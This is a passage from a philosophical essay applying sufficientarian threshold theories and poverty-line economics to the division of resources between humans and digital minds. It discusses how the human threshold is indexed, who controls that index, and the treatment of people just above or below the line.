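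Actual poverty lines often behave like this. Chen and Ravallion found that China's official line, which the government has revised twice since 1985, rose with average income but by a smaller percentage. It is harder to know why lines rise. Ravallion and Chen (2017) point out that a richer country might set a higher line because the same level of welfare costs more there, or because its people have adopted a more generous idea of poverty. They therefore treat a fixed line as the lower bound on a line that holds welfare constant, and a weakly relative line as the upper bound. The choice of line affects the trend in measured poverty as well as its level. By Ravallion's calculations, the number of people who are poor by the absolute standard has fallen over thirty years, while the number who are poor by their own country's standard has risen.

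### How the human share changes

The effect on digital minds depends on how fast the cost of bringing a human to the threshold grows compared with total wealth. Suppose this cost is proportional to X^e, where X is total wealth and e is a constant. If wealth rises by 1%, the cost per human rises by about e%. If the number of humans stays constant, the share of wealth needed to bring them all to the threshold is proportional to X^(e − 1).

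In the table, humans initially need 10% of total wealth, and total wealth then becomes 1,000 times larger. In the third row, half the original cost stays fixed and half rises in proportion to wealth.

| Index | Human share after growth | Guarantee per human, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (e = 0) | 0.01% | The same |
| e = 0.5 | About 0.3% | 32 times |
| Half fixed, half proportional | 5% | 500 times |
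| Constant share (e = 1) | 10% | 1,000 times |

A fixed cost leaves digital minds with 99.99% of everything, which is also the division that Shulman and Bostrom favour. A constant share leaves them with 90%, or about a tenth less. If digital minds are so numerous that each has barely enough to keep running, that tenth is taken from the poorest minds in the world so that humans can have a thousand times what was once enough. If e were above 1, the human share would grow. At e = 4/3, a thousandfold increase in wealth would raise it from 10% to 100%.

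Both middle rows combine a fixed standard with a relative one, and in both the threshold initially rises half as fast as wealth. The thresholds end up far apart because the fixed part of a sum becomes negligible as wealth grows, as it does in Ravallion and Chen's line and the World Bank's societal line. The societal line is 56% of the median when the median is $20 a day, and 50% when it is $20,000 a day. Economists designed these formulas for differences between today's countries, where the constant matters. In an astronomically rich economy, the lines would be nearly constant shares of income.

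Ravallion and Chen show how holding welfare constant can lead to a reasonable value of e. In a simple version chosen here for illustration, welfare is ln Y − b ln M, where Y is a person's income, M is average income, and b is the weight on relative income. Keeping welfare constant while M rises requires Y to rise in proportion to M^b. If average income and total wealth grow at the same rate, e equals b. It is 0 if people don't care about relative income and 1 if they care about nothing else. Ravallion and Chen consider the second case implausible.

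Ravallion and Chen cite two estimates from surveys that asked people what income they would need to get by. The estimate for eight European countries implies a value of 0.51, and the one for the United States implies about 0.6. With those values, the human share in the example would fall to between 0.3% and 0.6%. This is a large extrapolation from two estimates, because incomes have never risen a thousandfold while a single survey method was in use.

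The index also determines who bears the losses when wealth falls. In the earlier example, total wealth is 100, of which humans need 10. If half the wealth disappears, both groups lose half under a constant-share threshold, but under a fixed threshold humans still get 10 and digital minds fall from 90 to 40. Voters might favor an index that can rise but never fall. Under such an index, if wealth grew a thousandfold and the human share stayed constant, humans would be guaranteed 10,000 of 100,000 units. If a crash then destroyed 90% of wealth, humans would get all 10,000 units that remained.

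### Do people need more when they expect more?

Expectations tend to rise with living standards, both because people get used to what they have and because they compare themselves with others.

In the classic study of adaptation, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and the comparison group at 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The accident victims rated theirs at about 3.0, so the popular summary that people get used to anything is not quite right.

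Later work with better data also found less adaptation to money. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller, so whether people adapt to wealth depends partly on which aspect of well-being a researcher measures.

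Tying the threshold to contentment would be dangerous even if people adapted only partially. If they needed 2% more each year to stay as content as they were, the threshold would double in 35 years and grow a thousandfold in 350, without anyone feeling better off. If they could also get used to losing 2% a year, a government could halve their living standards in about 34 years without ever recording a shortfall. People's tendency to settle for little was already a reason to define the threshold by capabilities, and it is a stronger reason when the threshold moves, because the losses can accumulate.

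There is more evidence on comparison with others. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the second they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, where they would earn less but have more than others. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, found in American survey data that people with the same income reported less happiness when their neighbours earned more.

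Ravallion and Chen accept that relative income probably matters, but note that most of the evidence comes from rich countries and that tests based on self-reported satisfaction may be biased towards finding an effect. Many of the same studies find that absolute living standards matter too. In Malawi, Ravallion and Michael Lokshin found that very poor people benefited on balance from having better-off friends and neighbours, presumably because those friends and neighbours could help them. The pattern reversed at higher incomes.

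This is relevant to humans living beside rich digital minds, but nobody knows how far it applies to them. People compare themselves with neighbours, colleagues and relatives much more than with billionaires. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, and people still compete to be the best human player. Humans might regard digital wealth as they regard a chess engine's strength, or they might feel humiliated by it, especially if digital minds run the institutions humans depend on.

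### Goods that not everyone can have

Some goods, which economists call positional goods, are valuable only because other people have less of them. In Solnick and Hemenway's survey, people cared a great deal about being more attractive than others or getting more praise from a supervisor than others, but much less about having more holiday than others.

A threshold with absolute priority shouldn't include positional goods. If a good enough life required a home in the best tenth of locations, at least nine-tenths of households would always fall short, however much money they had. Larger payments would only raise the price of those homes. Claims to a better location would therefore keep taking priority over everything digital minds need.

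A good can be scarce without being positional. If digital minds buy up farmland to build power stations, food becomes more expensive, and people can go hungry even if they don't care how they compare with others. The threshold should take account of such price rises. It should also cover goods like Adam Smith's linen shirt, which labourers needed to appear in public without shame, as long as everyone can have them. A reasonable test is whether giving people the good would solve their problem even if digital minds remained far richer. If employers and banks start to require an expensive device, supplying it solves the problem, so its cost belongs in the guarantee. Supplying goods would not help people who are bothered only by digital minds being richer.

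### Should human discontent raise the threshold?

There is a serious argument for counting unhappiness that comes from living beside super-beneficiaries. If stage one measures welfare, and living beside them really does make people unhappy, their welfare is lower and the shortfall is real. Excluding this unhappiness because of its cause looks arbitrary, since the rule counts other unhappiness whatever its cause.

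Absolute priority would then permit troubling outcomes. In the worked example, ten humans have 20 points each and 100 digital minds have 80 each. Suppose each human loses a tenth of a point for every point by which digital minds are better off. The gap is 60, so each human drops to 14, and the total shortfall is 60 points. If resources can move freely, the remedy is to give each human 25 units instead of 20. This leaves digital minds at 75, which would be tolerable.

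But suppose the digital minds' resources are computer chips that humans can't use. The only way to remove the shortfall is to destroy chips until the digital minds are also at 20. The rule would then require destroying 6,000 points of digital welfare to relieve 60 points of human discontent, and humans would benefit only by no longer having richer neighbours.

A fixed capability threshold avoids this result. Discontent could still count at stage two, where it would be weighed equally against the digital minds' interests, including their interest in keeping what they have and any resentment they feel about human priority. It could also matter politically, because digital minds might agree to a higher threshold in exchange for peace if people won't accept an arrangement that leaves them far behind. A negotiated increase is safer than an index that rises automatically whenever humans say they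 are unhappy.

### Whose income counts

A relative threshold is based on the average or median income of a reference group. For a national poverty line, this group is usually the country's population. Once some of the population is digital, the choice of reference group can put the threshold at almost any level.

If ten humans each have $50,000 a year, a threshold at 60% of the median is $30,000. If 1,000 digital minds with $400 a year each then join the reference group, the median falls to $400 and the threshold to $240. Using the average instead of the median raises the threshold only to about $535. Anyone could therefore abolish the human guarantee by copying poor digital minds, even if those minds were content with $400 and had no wish to hurt anyone.

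If one super-beneficiary with $1 billion a year replaces the 1,000 poor minds, the median stays at $50,000. The average rises to $91 million, and 60% of that is about $55 million. Raising all ten humans to that level would take more than half of the total. With eleven such minds, the median would also rise to $1 billion.

It isn't obvious how to count digital minds or measure their incomes. If a thousand copies of a digital mind act together and share their memories, they could count as one member of the reference group or a thousand. A digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human and receives $1 million a year has $1,000 for each year it experiences, so statisticians could call it rich or poor, depending on whether they measure income per calendar year or per experienced year.

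Under the two-stage rule, counting only humans can make the threshold depend on itself, although it seems to solve this problem. If the second stage sends the whole surplus to digital minds, most humans may live on exactly the guarantee, which then becomes the median human income. A threshold set at 60% of the median would fall from $30,000 to $18,000 at the next revision and $10,800 at the one after. The World Bank's societal formula would eventually stop the fall. Starting from a median of $40 a day, the guarantee would drop below $2.50 after eight revisions and settle at $2.30. The World Bank doesn't use the formula to decide what the median person receives, so this result doesn't count against it as a statistic.

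One could instead set the threshold at a fixed fraction of total output divided by the number of humans. Copying digital minds wouldn't affect this threshold directly, and there would be no circularity, but it is the same as the constant share with e equal to 1.

### The case for a fixed threshold

Adler and colleagues prefer a threshold that doesn't depend on the distribution. They think of it as a poverty line, and object that if the line is a percentage of the median, a country with a very high median income can count as poorer than one with a very low median. For example, if the line is 60% of the median, a country with a median income of $100,000 where a fifth of people have $50,000 would have a poverty rate of 20%, while a country where everyone has $2,000 would have no poverty. They add that a fixed threshold gives policy debates a clear focus, and that people can easily test the effect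 of raising or lowering it.

A relative threshold creates another problem for the two-stage rule. Suppose digital minds become richer and every human stays as well off as before. With a fixed threshold, this is an improvement. If the threshold rises with average income, humans who were just at the threshold are now below it. The outcome then ranks as worse although nobody has lost anything, so the rule would violate the strong Pareto principle. Ravallion and Chen's axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when everyone's income grows in the same proportion.

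Adler and colleagues, however, define the threshold in units of well-being and treat income as an approximation. Their argument therefore counts against setting the threshold at a share of median income, but it doesn't support tying it to a fixed bundle of goods. If Sen is right about linen shirts, a fixed level of well-being may well cost more as a society grows richer, though a formula wouldn't set the increase.

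The second index is probably the best one for the two-stage rule. It fixes what people should be able to do and updates the cost using the prices humans pay. The value of e can then be found by checking what people need to take part in society, and it could change. It might be about 0.5 while economies grow as they do now, and close to zero once everyone can afford whatever social life requires.

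### Greatly extended lives

New technology is harder to deal with because it can change what people can do. In 1900, nobody could cure most bacterial infections. Today, a person who can't get antibiotics clearly lacks something a good enough life requires. Gough's distinction covers this case well, since health was always the need and antibiotics became a way to meet it.

A treatment that let people live for 800 years would be a harder case. If it cost $1,000 per person per year, giving it to eight billion people would take 8% of today's output. At $1 million, it would take 80 times today's output, or 8% of an economy a thousand times larger. Longer lives would also increase the number of humans, which raises separate problems.

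A person who dies at eighty while their friends live on for seven centuries misses a great deal. Perhaps they also can't make the plans, or keep the jobs, that their society has come to expect. So eighty good years may no longer be enough, even if they were before life-extending treatment existed. But it is hard to believe that the last hundred years of an 800-year human life should have absolute priority over digital minds that have hardly lived.

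The guarantee could cover a normal lifespan at first. People who wanted longer lives could claim the treatment from the surplus under the second stage of the rule, where their interest in living would count as much as any digital mind's. Once the treatment became cheap and nearly everyone had it, people could reorganise society around long lives, and lacking it would start to seem like lacking antibiotics. The guarantee could then include it. How cheap and how widespread the treatment must be before that happens is a political choice.

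### Who controls the index

Anyone who can change the index can move huge amounts of wealth without appearing to change the rule. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, with a human share of 10%, raising the threshold by 1% would transfer $100 trillion a year, about as much as the world produces now.

People already argue over how to measure poverty when much less is at stake. PRB's *How Poverty in the United States Is Measured and Why It Matters* explains that several American programmes tie eligibility to a poverty measure. Children, for example, qualified for the health programme Medicaid if their family's income was no more than 133% of the poverty line. FREOPP, a US think tank, reports that Kevin Corinth of the American Enterprise Institute warned that switching to a different official measure could effectively raise the line by 20% in 2024 and by 34% within ten years, unless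 Congress acted. Many experts prefer the alternative measure on its merits, but outsiders often cannot tell whether someone supports a new method because it is more accurate or because of who would gain.

Humans who control the index could inflate it by declaring luxuries necessary or by adding each new technology as soon as it appears. Digital minds or their owners could lower it by putting cheaper substitutes in the bundle or by using a price index dominated by computing. The easiest way to lower it is to do nothing, because a payment that nobody adjusts for inflation of 3% a year loses half its purchasing power in 24 years.

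Gough recommends that experts and ordinary people decide together what counts as a necessity, in a debate as free of vested interests as possible. In this case everyone has a vested interest, including the experts, because each is either human or digital. A council with equal numbers of humans and digital minds, like the one that could choose the initial threshold, would at least make it difficult for one side to change the index alone.

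Limits agreed in advance would help too. They could keep the threshold between the cost of a basic bundle and a weakly relative line, as Ravallion and Chen's pair of bounds suggests. Because a weakly relative line becomes a constant share in a very rich economy, the upper limit should also cap the total human share, except when humans need more than that to afford the basic bundle. Apart from adjustments for price changes, the threshold could move by no more than, say, 2% a year, so that a council that fell under one side's control could do only gradual damage before being replaced.

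These limits would have to last a long time. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at historical intervals, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal lifespan. They conclude that human security requires extremely stable economic protections, which is a good reason to make the basic bundle and the cap very difficult to repeal. The detailed index should be easier to revise so that mistakes in its formula can be corrected.

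## Humans just above the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 20 and one of the ten humans in the worked example has 25 units, which give 25 points of welfare. A digital mind gains 10 points from each unit. If stage two maximises total welfare, the rule takes five units from the human, who loses 5 points, and gives them to a digital mind, which gains 50. Taking a sixth unit would leave the human at 19, below the threshold, so the rule forbids it however much a digital mind would gain.

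Many philosophers distrust jumps of this kind. Timmer quotes Paula Casal, who finds it strange that people could "suddenly plummet" from absolute priority to none, and Richard Arneson, who thinks a small change in what matters morally shouldn't produce a large change in what we ought to do. Under the two-stage rule, people fall only to equal weight, but that makes little practical difference to a human at 20.1 who competes with a digital mind ten times as efficient.

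Timmer replies that theories without thresholds have such jumps too. John Rawls, for example, gives basic liberties absolute priority over income. This only partly defends the jump at 20, because liberty and income are different goods, whereas the units just below and just above the threshold are units of the same thing.

### Why humans end up exactly at the line

If moving one unit from the human at 25 to a digital mind raises the total, so does moving the next. A second stage that maximizes the total would therefore keep moving units until the human reaches 20. Even if digital minds gained only 1.1 points per unit, the human would lose all five units, for a net gain of half a point.

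Diminishing returns would make matters worse for most humans. A human keeps a unit of resources above the threshold only if no digital mind would gain more from it. Digital minds may also have diminishing returns, but someone can always make new ones that have nothing yet.

Ordinary sufficientarianism treats the human at 25 differently. The negative thesis holds that claims end at the threshold, so justice gives no reason to move the five units or to leave them where they are. Under the two-stage rule, the human still has a claim to the units, but the digital mind's claim outweighs it, though the two count equally point for point. The two-stage rule is more generous to the human in theory, but it requires a transfer that the negative thesis would only permit.

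### Beverly Hills and the hospital

Roger Crisp's Beverly Hills case is probably the best-known argument that priority for the worse off ends above some level of welfare. Ten rich people have a welfare level of 80, and 10,000 super-rich people have 90. You can give fine wine to only one group, raising each member's welfare by two points. Crisp thinks it would be absurd to favour the ten because they are worse off. Even if the groups were the same size, he sees no reason to put the rich before the super-rich.

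Crisp's argument supports the two-stage rule more than it supports a complete end to claims. He says that only the amounts of welfare matter above the threshold, and he suggests utilitarianism as one plausible principle there. A second stage that picks the greatest sum is utilitarian. But in the Beverly Hills case, everyone is far above the threshold and the question is who gets a present. Taking five units from someone at 25 is harder to accept than not giving a rich person a bottle of wine.

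Casal (2007) objects that the negative thesis ignores inequalities that matter. Axelsen and Shields (2025), in *How Thresholds Matter*, quote her main examples. A hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort receives a donation of visitors' rooms, delicious meals and films. If the administrators arbitrarily give all these luxuries to a few patients, they act unfairly, even though nobody lacks anything essential. After a tsunami, the wealthiest should donate most, but someone who ignores differences above the threshold can't explain why a billionaire should give more than a person who barely has enough. They also can't prefer a progressive tax to a regressive one if both leave everyone with enough. According to Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace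 them.

The two-stage rule avoids this objection only if the second stage is sensitive to distribution. Suppose there are 50 units of wine to divide among the ten humans, and digital minds can't use any of it. If each unit always adds one point of welfare, the total is the same whether one human gets all the wine or each gets five units. A second stage that aimed for equal welfare would require sharing the wine. Maximizing total welfare would also require sharing if each extra unit gave its owner less pleasure than the last.

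Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that under the negative thesis nobody would stay above the line for long. Widerquist assumes that a society can give every healthy person enough income, that it can never prevent all the illnesses and accidents that push people below the line, and that spending more would always prevent some of them. Lowering the speed limit by one mile an hour slightly lengthens journeys for drivers above the line and saves a few people from death or serious injury. If trivial losses above the line never count against serious losses below it, the government must keep lowering the limit until the roads are completely safe, cars have disappeared, or a further cut would push more people below the line than it saved. By the same reasoning, the government would have to shut down the chocolate industry, because lorries carrying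 chocolate sometimes hit people.

Stage one of the two-stage rule has the same effect, because it puts human shortfalls before everything else. The rule could therefore require taking everything humans have above the line to treat rare diseases before digital minds received anything.

### The shift thesis

Shields proposed a way to keep the threshold without being indifferent to people above it. *Reply to Critics* (Shields 2017) restates this proposal, the shift thesis, as the claim that the importance of giving someone a little more starts to change at a different rate when that person reaches the threshold. That importance doesn't have to fall to zero, or even fall suddenly.

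Shields describes two ways this could happen. A reason can run out, as when someone has all the autonomy they need to form beliefs freely, although more autonomy might still make them happier. Or a reason can weaken until it is weaker than another that stays constant. Suppose need gives us a reason of weight 25 − w to help a person at welfare w, some other consideration gives us a reason of weight 5 at every level, and the stronger reason determines how important a further point of welfare is. Need is the stronger reason up to 20, and the other consideration is stronger after that. The importance of a further point therefore falls steadily to 5 at welfare 20 and then stays constant, without a sudden jump.

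The two-stage rule fits the definition too, but the change at the line is abrupt because the rule gives absolute priority to people below it. Shields rejects absolute priority. Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, thinks this leaves the shift thesis in difficulty. If other reasons can outweigh the reason to bring people up to the line, having enough becomes one consideration among many. If nothing can outweigh it, and fairness takes over above the line, the view is hard to tell apart from egalitarian theories that also value other things. For the two-stage rule, the second problem is only about whether to call it sufficientarian, which doesn't affect how the rule treats a human at 25.

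How humans above the threshold fare depends on which principle applies there, and the shift thesis leaves that open. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields's position as agnostic about inequalities above the threshold rather than indifferent to them. In the worked example with 100 digital minds, each human gets 50 points under equal welfare and 20 under the greatest sum. Both allocations are consistent with the idea that human claims continue above the threshold, so that idea alone doesn't guarantee humans anything.

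Nielsen also defends the negative thesis against a numerical example. Imagine two societies of six people in which 5 points are enough. In one, everybody has 5. In the other, one person has 5 and the rest have 1,000. Under the negative thesis, we have no reason to prefer the second, although nobody is worse off there. Nielsen answers that the numbers are misleading, because if 5 already stands for good health, decent housing, a stable income and an autonomous life, it is unclear what having two hundred times as much would mean. Shields replies that it is odd to trust the numbers below the threshold but not above it. He adds that these inequalities wouldn't matter under the negative thesis even if they were possible, so denying that they are possible doesn't defend it.

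This dispute matters more once digital minds exist. If Nielsen is right, a very well-off digital mind's gain of 50 points may not be comparable with a human's loss of 5, and the argument for taking the human's five units fails. But those units could instead raise ten impoverished digital minds from zero to 5 points each, a gain that also totals 50 points and isn't hard to imagine.

### Claims outside the bounds of justice

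Axelsen and Shields argue that people debating the negative thesis have confused the demands of justice with its bounds. The demands settle conflicts between claims, while the bounds determine which claims count. For example, nobody has a claim of justice to a fiancé supplied by the state, however much they would benefit. Casal's hospital is a strong counterexample if the negative thesis is about demands. But if the thesis is about bounds, it implies that patients who have enough have no claim of justice to the luxuries, and pointing to the unequal result doesn't refute it. A critic would have to show that the bound is in the wrong place.

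Axelsen and Shields consider three explanations for why having enough might put a person's further claims out of bounds:

- **The goods are satiable.** Someone with enough vitamin K gains nothing from more, so they have no claim to keep their spare supplements from a person with a deficiency. But extra resources can nearly always make people a little healthier or safer, so this doesn't cover everything justice is concerned with.
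- **Justice is satiable.** On Martha Nussbaum's view, a flourishing person could still become healthier, but justice requires only what people need to flourish. Axelsen and Shields find this more promising, although its supporters have to explain why justice should be about flourishing and nothing else.
- **We should define justice this way.** Conceptual engineers change concepts to serve a purpose, as campaigners did when they extended "marriage" to same-sex couples. If we stopped calling the complaints of the very rich injustices, the word might do more for people who have too little. Axelsen and Shields think this needs support from another argument, because it doesn't explain why disadvantages below the line matter more.

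The effect on a human at 25 depends on whose claims this excludes. If only humans lose their claims once they have enough, digital minds get every unit above the line, even one that would give a human 3 points and a digital mind 1. That is harsher on the human than the two-stage rule, which would let the human keep that unit.

If everyone loses their claims at 20, the digital minds do too. In the worked example, 600 units remain once all the humans and all 100 digital minds are at 20. No one would have a claim of distributive justice to those units, so property law, bargaining or generosity would determine who gets them. Humans who already owned them might well keep them.

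On either version, treating the threshold as a bound means giving up the second stage. The argument from redefining justice also does not suit people just above the threshold well, because it is meant to stop the rich from crowding out the poor, and the human at 25 is poor compared with a super-beneficiary.

### Changing the rule to protect people above the line

Several changes would leave humans with more than 20 points in at least some circumstances. The table shows each human's welfare in the worked example, with 1,000 units and a greatest-sum second stage.

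| Version of the rule | 100 digital minds, 10 points per unit | 100 digital minds, 1,000 points per unit | 10,000 digital minds, 10 points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Threshold of 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second threshold at 40, with 15-fold weight for humans up to it | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weights for humans that fade from 20 to 1 | 30.5 | 20 | 30.5 |
| The same fading weights for all minds | 30.5 | 20 | 20 |
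| Upper limit of 60 for all minds | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Raising the threshold is the simplest change, but it only moves the jump in priority. With the threshold at 30, a human at 35 can lose five units to a digital mind, while a human at 29.9 has absolute priority over all digital minds. Crisp suggests raising the threshold when critics find it too low. Yitzhak Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, calls this a two-edged sword for anyone who believes in absolute priority. The higher the threshold, the harder it is to believe that a tiny benefit to someone just below it outweighs large benefits to many people just above it.

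A second, higher threshold could have a weaker priority. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, describes Robert Huseby's proposal to separate the level people urgently need to reach from the much higher level at which justice requires nothing more for them. Suppose the guarantee stays at 20, and human points between 20 and 40 count 15 times as much as digital points. Each unit then does more weighted good when it goes to humans, so the humans rise to 40. But if digital minds improved from 14 points per unit to 16, the humans would fall back to 20. The higher threshold can also become a new ceiling, as Widerquist warns, and in this example no human gets past 40. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes combining a fixed threshold with one that moves with relative fairness, but people would then have to decide whether to include digital minds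 in the comparison.

Weights that fade out make the decline gradual. Let each extra point of human welfare have a weight of 20 at the threshold, falling in a straight line to 1 at welfare 40. The weight at welfare w is then

20 − 0.95(w − 20).

Humans get the next unit as long as this weight exceeds the 10 points a digital mind would gain from it. The two are equal when w is about 30.5. The humans then receive about 105 units more than the guarantee, and the digital minds average about 69.5 points instead of 80. If digital minds gained 15 points per unit, humans would end up at about 25.3. At 20 points per unit or more, humans get only the guarantee, so the extra weight makes no difference at 1,000. The jump at the line is smaller but remains, because a point just below the line still has absolute priority.

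Giving human points extra weight also means that stage two no longer treats humans and digital minds equally. Using the same weights for everyone would fix that. With 100 digital minds, the humans still get 30.5, because the digital minds are all above 40 and so have a weight of 1. With 10,000, each digital mind has less than one point, so it also gets a weight of 20, and the humans return to the guaranteed level. This seems fair, since a human at 30 has little reason to complain about losing resources to minds that have almost nothing. The idea is similar to the "weak negative thesis" described in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, on which inequality between two people matters less as both have more.

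Another approach is Ingrid Robeyns's limitarianism, the view that nobody should have too much. Hickey argues that sufficientarians have good reason to adopt it because it explains which inequalities above the threshold matter. The gap between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 may not matter, while the gap between $15,000 and $1 million does. If no mind in the worked example may have more than 60 points, the 100 digital minds reach the limit with 600 units, and the remaining 200 units raise the humans to 40 points.

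This is the only change in the table that helps humans more as digital minds become more efficient. At 1,000 points per unit, everyone reaches 60, but 394 units are wasted because nobody may use them. Copying also defeats the limit, since 134 digital minds are enough to use up the whole surplus.

### Keeping what one already has

Many people would mind losing five units much more than never having had them. *Sufficientarianism, Thresholds, and Climate Loss and Damage* points out a related gap in one account of climate harm. That account defines harm as falling below a threshold, so it leaves unclear how to respond to losses above it. By that definition, moving a person from 25 to 20 does no harm. But a family that has to leave the home it planned its life around has lost something, even if the next home is good enough.

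Stage two could therefore apply only to new resources. If all ten humans have 25 units, this protects the 50 units they hold above the guarantee and leaves the digital minds with 500 fewer points. That loss doesn't grow with the economy. If total resources rose from 1,000 units to a million, the protected units would fall from 5% of the total to 0.005%.

The drawback, as with property rights in general, is that the largest owners get the most protection. A human with 500 units would keep the 480 units above the threshold, which could have given digital minds 4,800 points. Protecting holdings only up to 40 units, and only for the present owner's lifetime, would let most families keep their homes without preserving great fortunes forever.

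### Living close to the line

One accident could leave a person at exactly 20 without enough. *Health sufficientarianism and health inequality* (2026) argues that we should worry about social inequality in health because of the underlying risk of absolute deficiency, not because of the inequality itself. If so, a person's security matters as well as their present level. Someone at 21 with a dangerous job may have a stronger complaint than someone at 20 with a safe job.

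Suppose each human has a one-in-ten chance every year of an accident that takes away 5 points. A safety margin that keeps everyone at 25 takes 50 extra units a year. A common fund that compensates people afterwards takes 5 units a year, because it covers one accident on average. The fund is clearly better when money can repair the damage. But Widerquist notes that money can't undo an injury, and a person who starts at 25 and permanently loses 5 points still has enough.

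The margin needs a limit. If stage one minimises expected shortfalls, even the remotest risk to a human takes priority over digital minds. If each of the ten humans had a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing 30 points, stage one would require keeping them all at 50. That would take 300 units beyond the guarantee to protect against a loss that one of them would suffer about once in 100,000 years.

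The rule also gives people little reason to work or save. If the guarantee tops everyone up to 20 units and stage two takes whatever they have above that, a person who earns 12 receives 8, a person who earns 30 loses 10, and both end up with 20. This is in effect a 100% tax on earnings. Anyone who saves two units for next year loses them too, so it makes sense to spend any surplus before the next assessment. People without savings then depend entirely on the common fund when something goes wrong.

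A greatest-sum second stage would correct part of this. Suppose each human could produce 10 units but would do so only if allowed to keep 3. Taking everything would yield nothing, because the humans wouldn't work. If they keep 3 units, the other 7 go to digital minds, who gain 70 points, and the humans rise to 23, not counting the effort of working. Widerquist remarks that sufficientarians find it harder than followers of Rawls to accept well-off people's demands for incentives. The second stage would allow the incentive here because letting the humans keep 3 units produces a higher total.

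But this works only while human labour is worth its wage. If a digital mind can do the same job for one unit, paying a human three no longer raises the total, and the human goes back to 20. A law could still let people keep, say, 30% of what they earn above the threshold, but that would leave less for digital minds.

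## Absolute priority for humans below the threshold

A human just below the threshold has first claim on whatever resources are needed to gain the last fraction of a point, even if millions of digital minds go without. Philosophers who defend absolute priority are usually concerned with much worse deprivation.

### Chocolates and pain relief

Crisp asks us to choose between relieving the pain of a few badly off people and giving one chocolate each to a great many rich people. Widerquist explains that if the chocolates have any fixed weight, however small, giving them out must be better once there are enough rich people. Suppose relieving one badly off person's pain is worth 50 points, a chocolate is worth 0.01, and points for the badly off count a thousand times as much. Giving out chocolates is then better than relieving that person's pain if more than five million rich people get one. Giving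 the badly off a larger weight raises that number, but under absolute priority no number of chocolates can outweigh the pain relief.

Copying makes this argument more urgent. If a thousand digital minds doubled in number every month, they would pass five million in just over a year. A human whose pain relief was safe at the start could lose it by then to trivial digital pleasures.

T. M. Scanlon's transmitter room is a similar case. A worker is suffering electric shocks, and the only way to stop them is to interrupt live coverage of the World Cup final. Most people would interrupt it, however many viewers were watching. Knight shares that intuition but doesn't trust it, because we picture one particular victim and an anonymous audience. In Knight's example, an airport can repair its shabbiest terminal with no risk of serious injury, or build a new one, which would probably cause a handful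 of serious injuries. The new terminal would only give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings. Knight thinks it is permissible to build it.

But the cases also differ in that each builder faces a small risk, while the worker in the transmitter room is certain to suffer. Someone can accept the new terminal and still insist on rescuing the worker.

There is a good case for refusing to accept severe, certain harm in exchange for any number of small pleasures. But the two-stage rule also puts a slight human shortfall ahead of large gains for digital minds, even those that have nothing at all. Raising a digital mind from zero to 80 points gives it far more than a small pleasure.

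### Frankfurt's medicine

Harry Frankfurt imagines ten people who each need five units of medicine to live, when only forty units are available. If everyone received an equal share of four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt concluded that when some people must go without enough, we should maximise the number who have enough.

The usual objection is that this favours people near the line over people far below it. Knight calls this the inverted priority objection, and the headcount version of stage one also faced it. Susumu Cato and Hun Chung give an example in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* (2025). If a welfare level of 10 is enough, a headcount ranks three people at 10, 2 and 1 above the same people at 9, 8 and 8.

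Knight notes that sufficientarians can escape the objection by trying to bring people as close to enough as possible, but some who do this seem to get the medicine case wrong. The table compares four versions of stage one. The second column measures people by how much medicine they have. The third measures them by welfare, assuming that survivors have 20 points, people who die with four units of medicine have 1 (because their deaths are a little easier), and people who die with none have 0.

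| Version of stage one | Medicine, by units held | Medicine, by welfare | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Save eight | Save eight | 10, 2, 1 |
| Sum of shortfalls | Tie | Save eight | 9, 8, 8 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | Equal shares | Save eight | 9, 8, 8 |
| Worst off first | Equal shares | Equal shares | 9, 8, 8 |

Much of the trouble comes from assuming that four-fifths of a dose does four-fifths as much good as a full one. Measured by welfare, the total shortfall is 190 with equal shares and 40 if eight people are saved. If each shortfall is squared before adding, the totals are 3,610 and 800. Both versions therefore give sensible answers in both cases. A rule that always helps the worst off first would still let all ten people die to spare two of them a slightly harder death.

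### The lifeboat dispute

Philosophers call situations like Frankfurt's "lifeboat cases". In 2017, Chung argued that versions of sufficientarianism that don't count how many people have enough give the wrong answer in these cases. Chung also argued that the sudden change at the threshold makes moral judgements discontinuous, so two nearly identical outcomes can rank very differently.

Chung's alternative, prospect utilitarianism, adds up everyone's utility using a curve borrowed from psychology. Below the threshold, each extra unit of utility is worth more than the last, and above it, each is worth less, so it is better to bring one person all the way to the threshold than to bring two people halfway. It also supports saving the eight in the medicine case, without relying on absolute priority.

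Ben Davies replied in 2022 that sufficientarians can save the eight too, because they can consider how large a benefit survival is. Davies also argued that sufficientarian judgements can be continuous once we include everything that matters, such as autonomy, and not only welfare. Lasse Nielsen defended the threshold by arguing that some values are satiable, so it shouldn't surprise us that there is a special point where someone has enough.

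Cato and Chung answer with formal definitions. If the threshold is a level of autonomy, the jump reappears at that level, because a person slightly below it still counts as not having enough. Satiable values don't explain the jump either, because a person's autonomy could rise smoothly with their resources and then stop rising.

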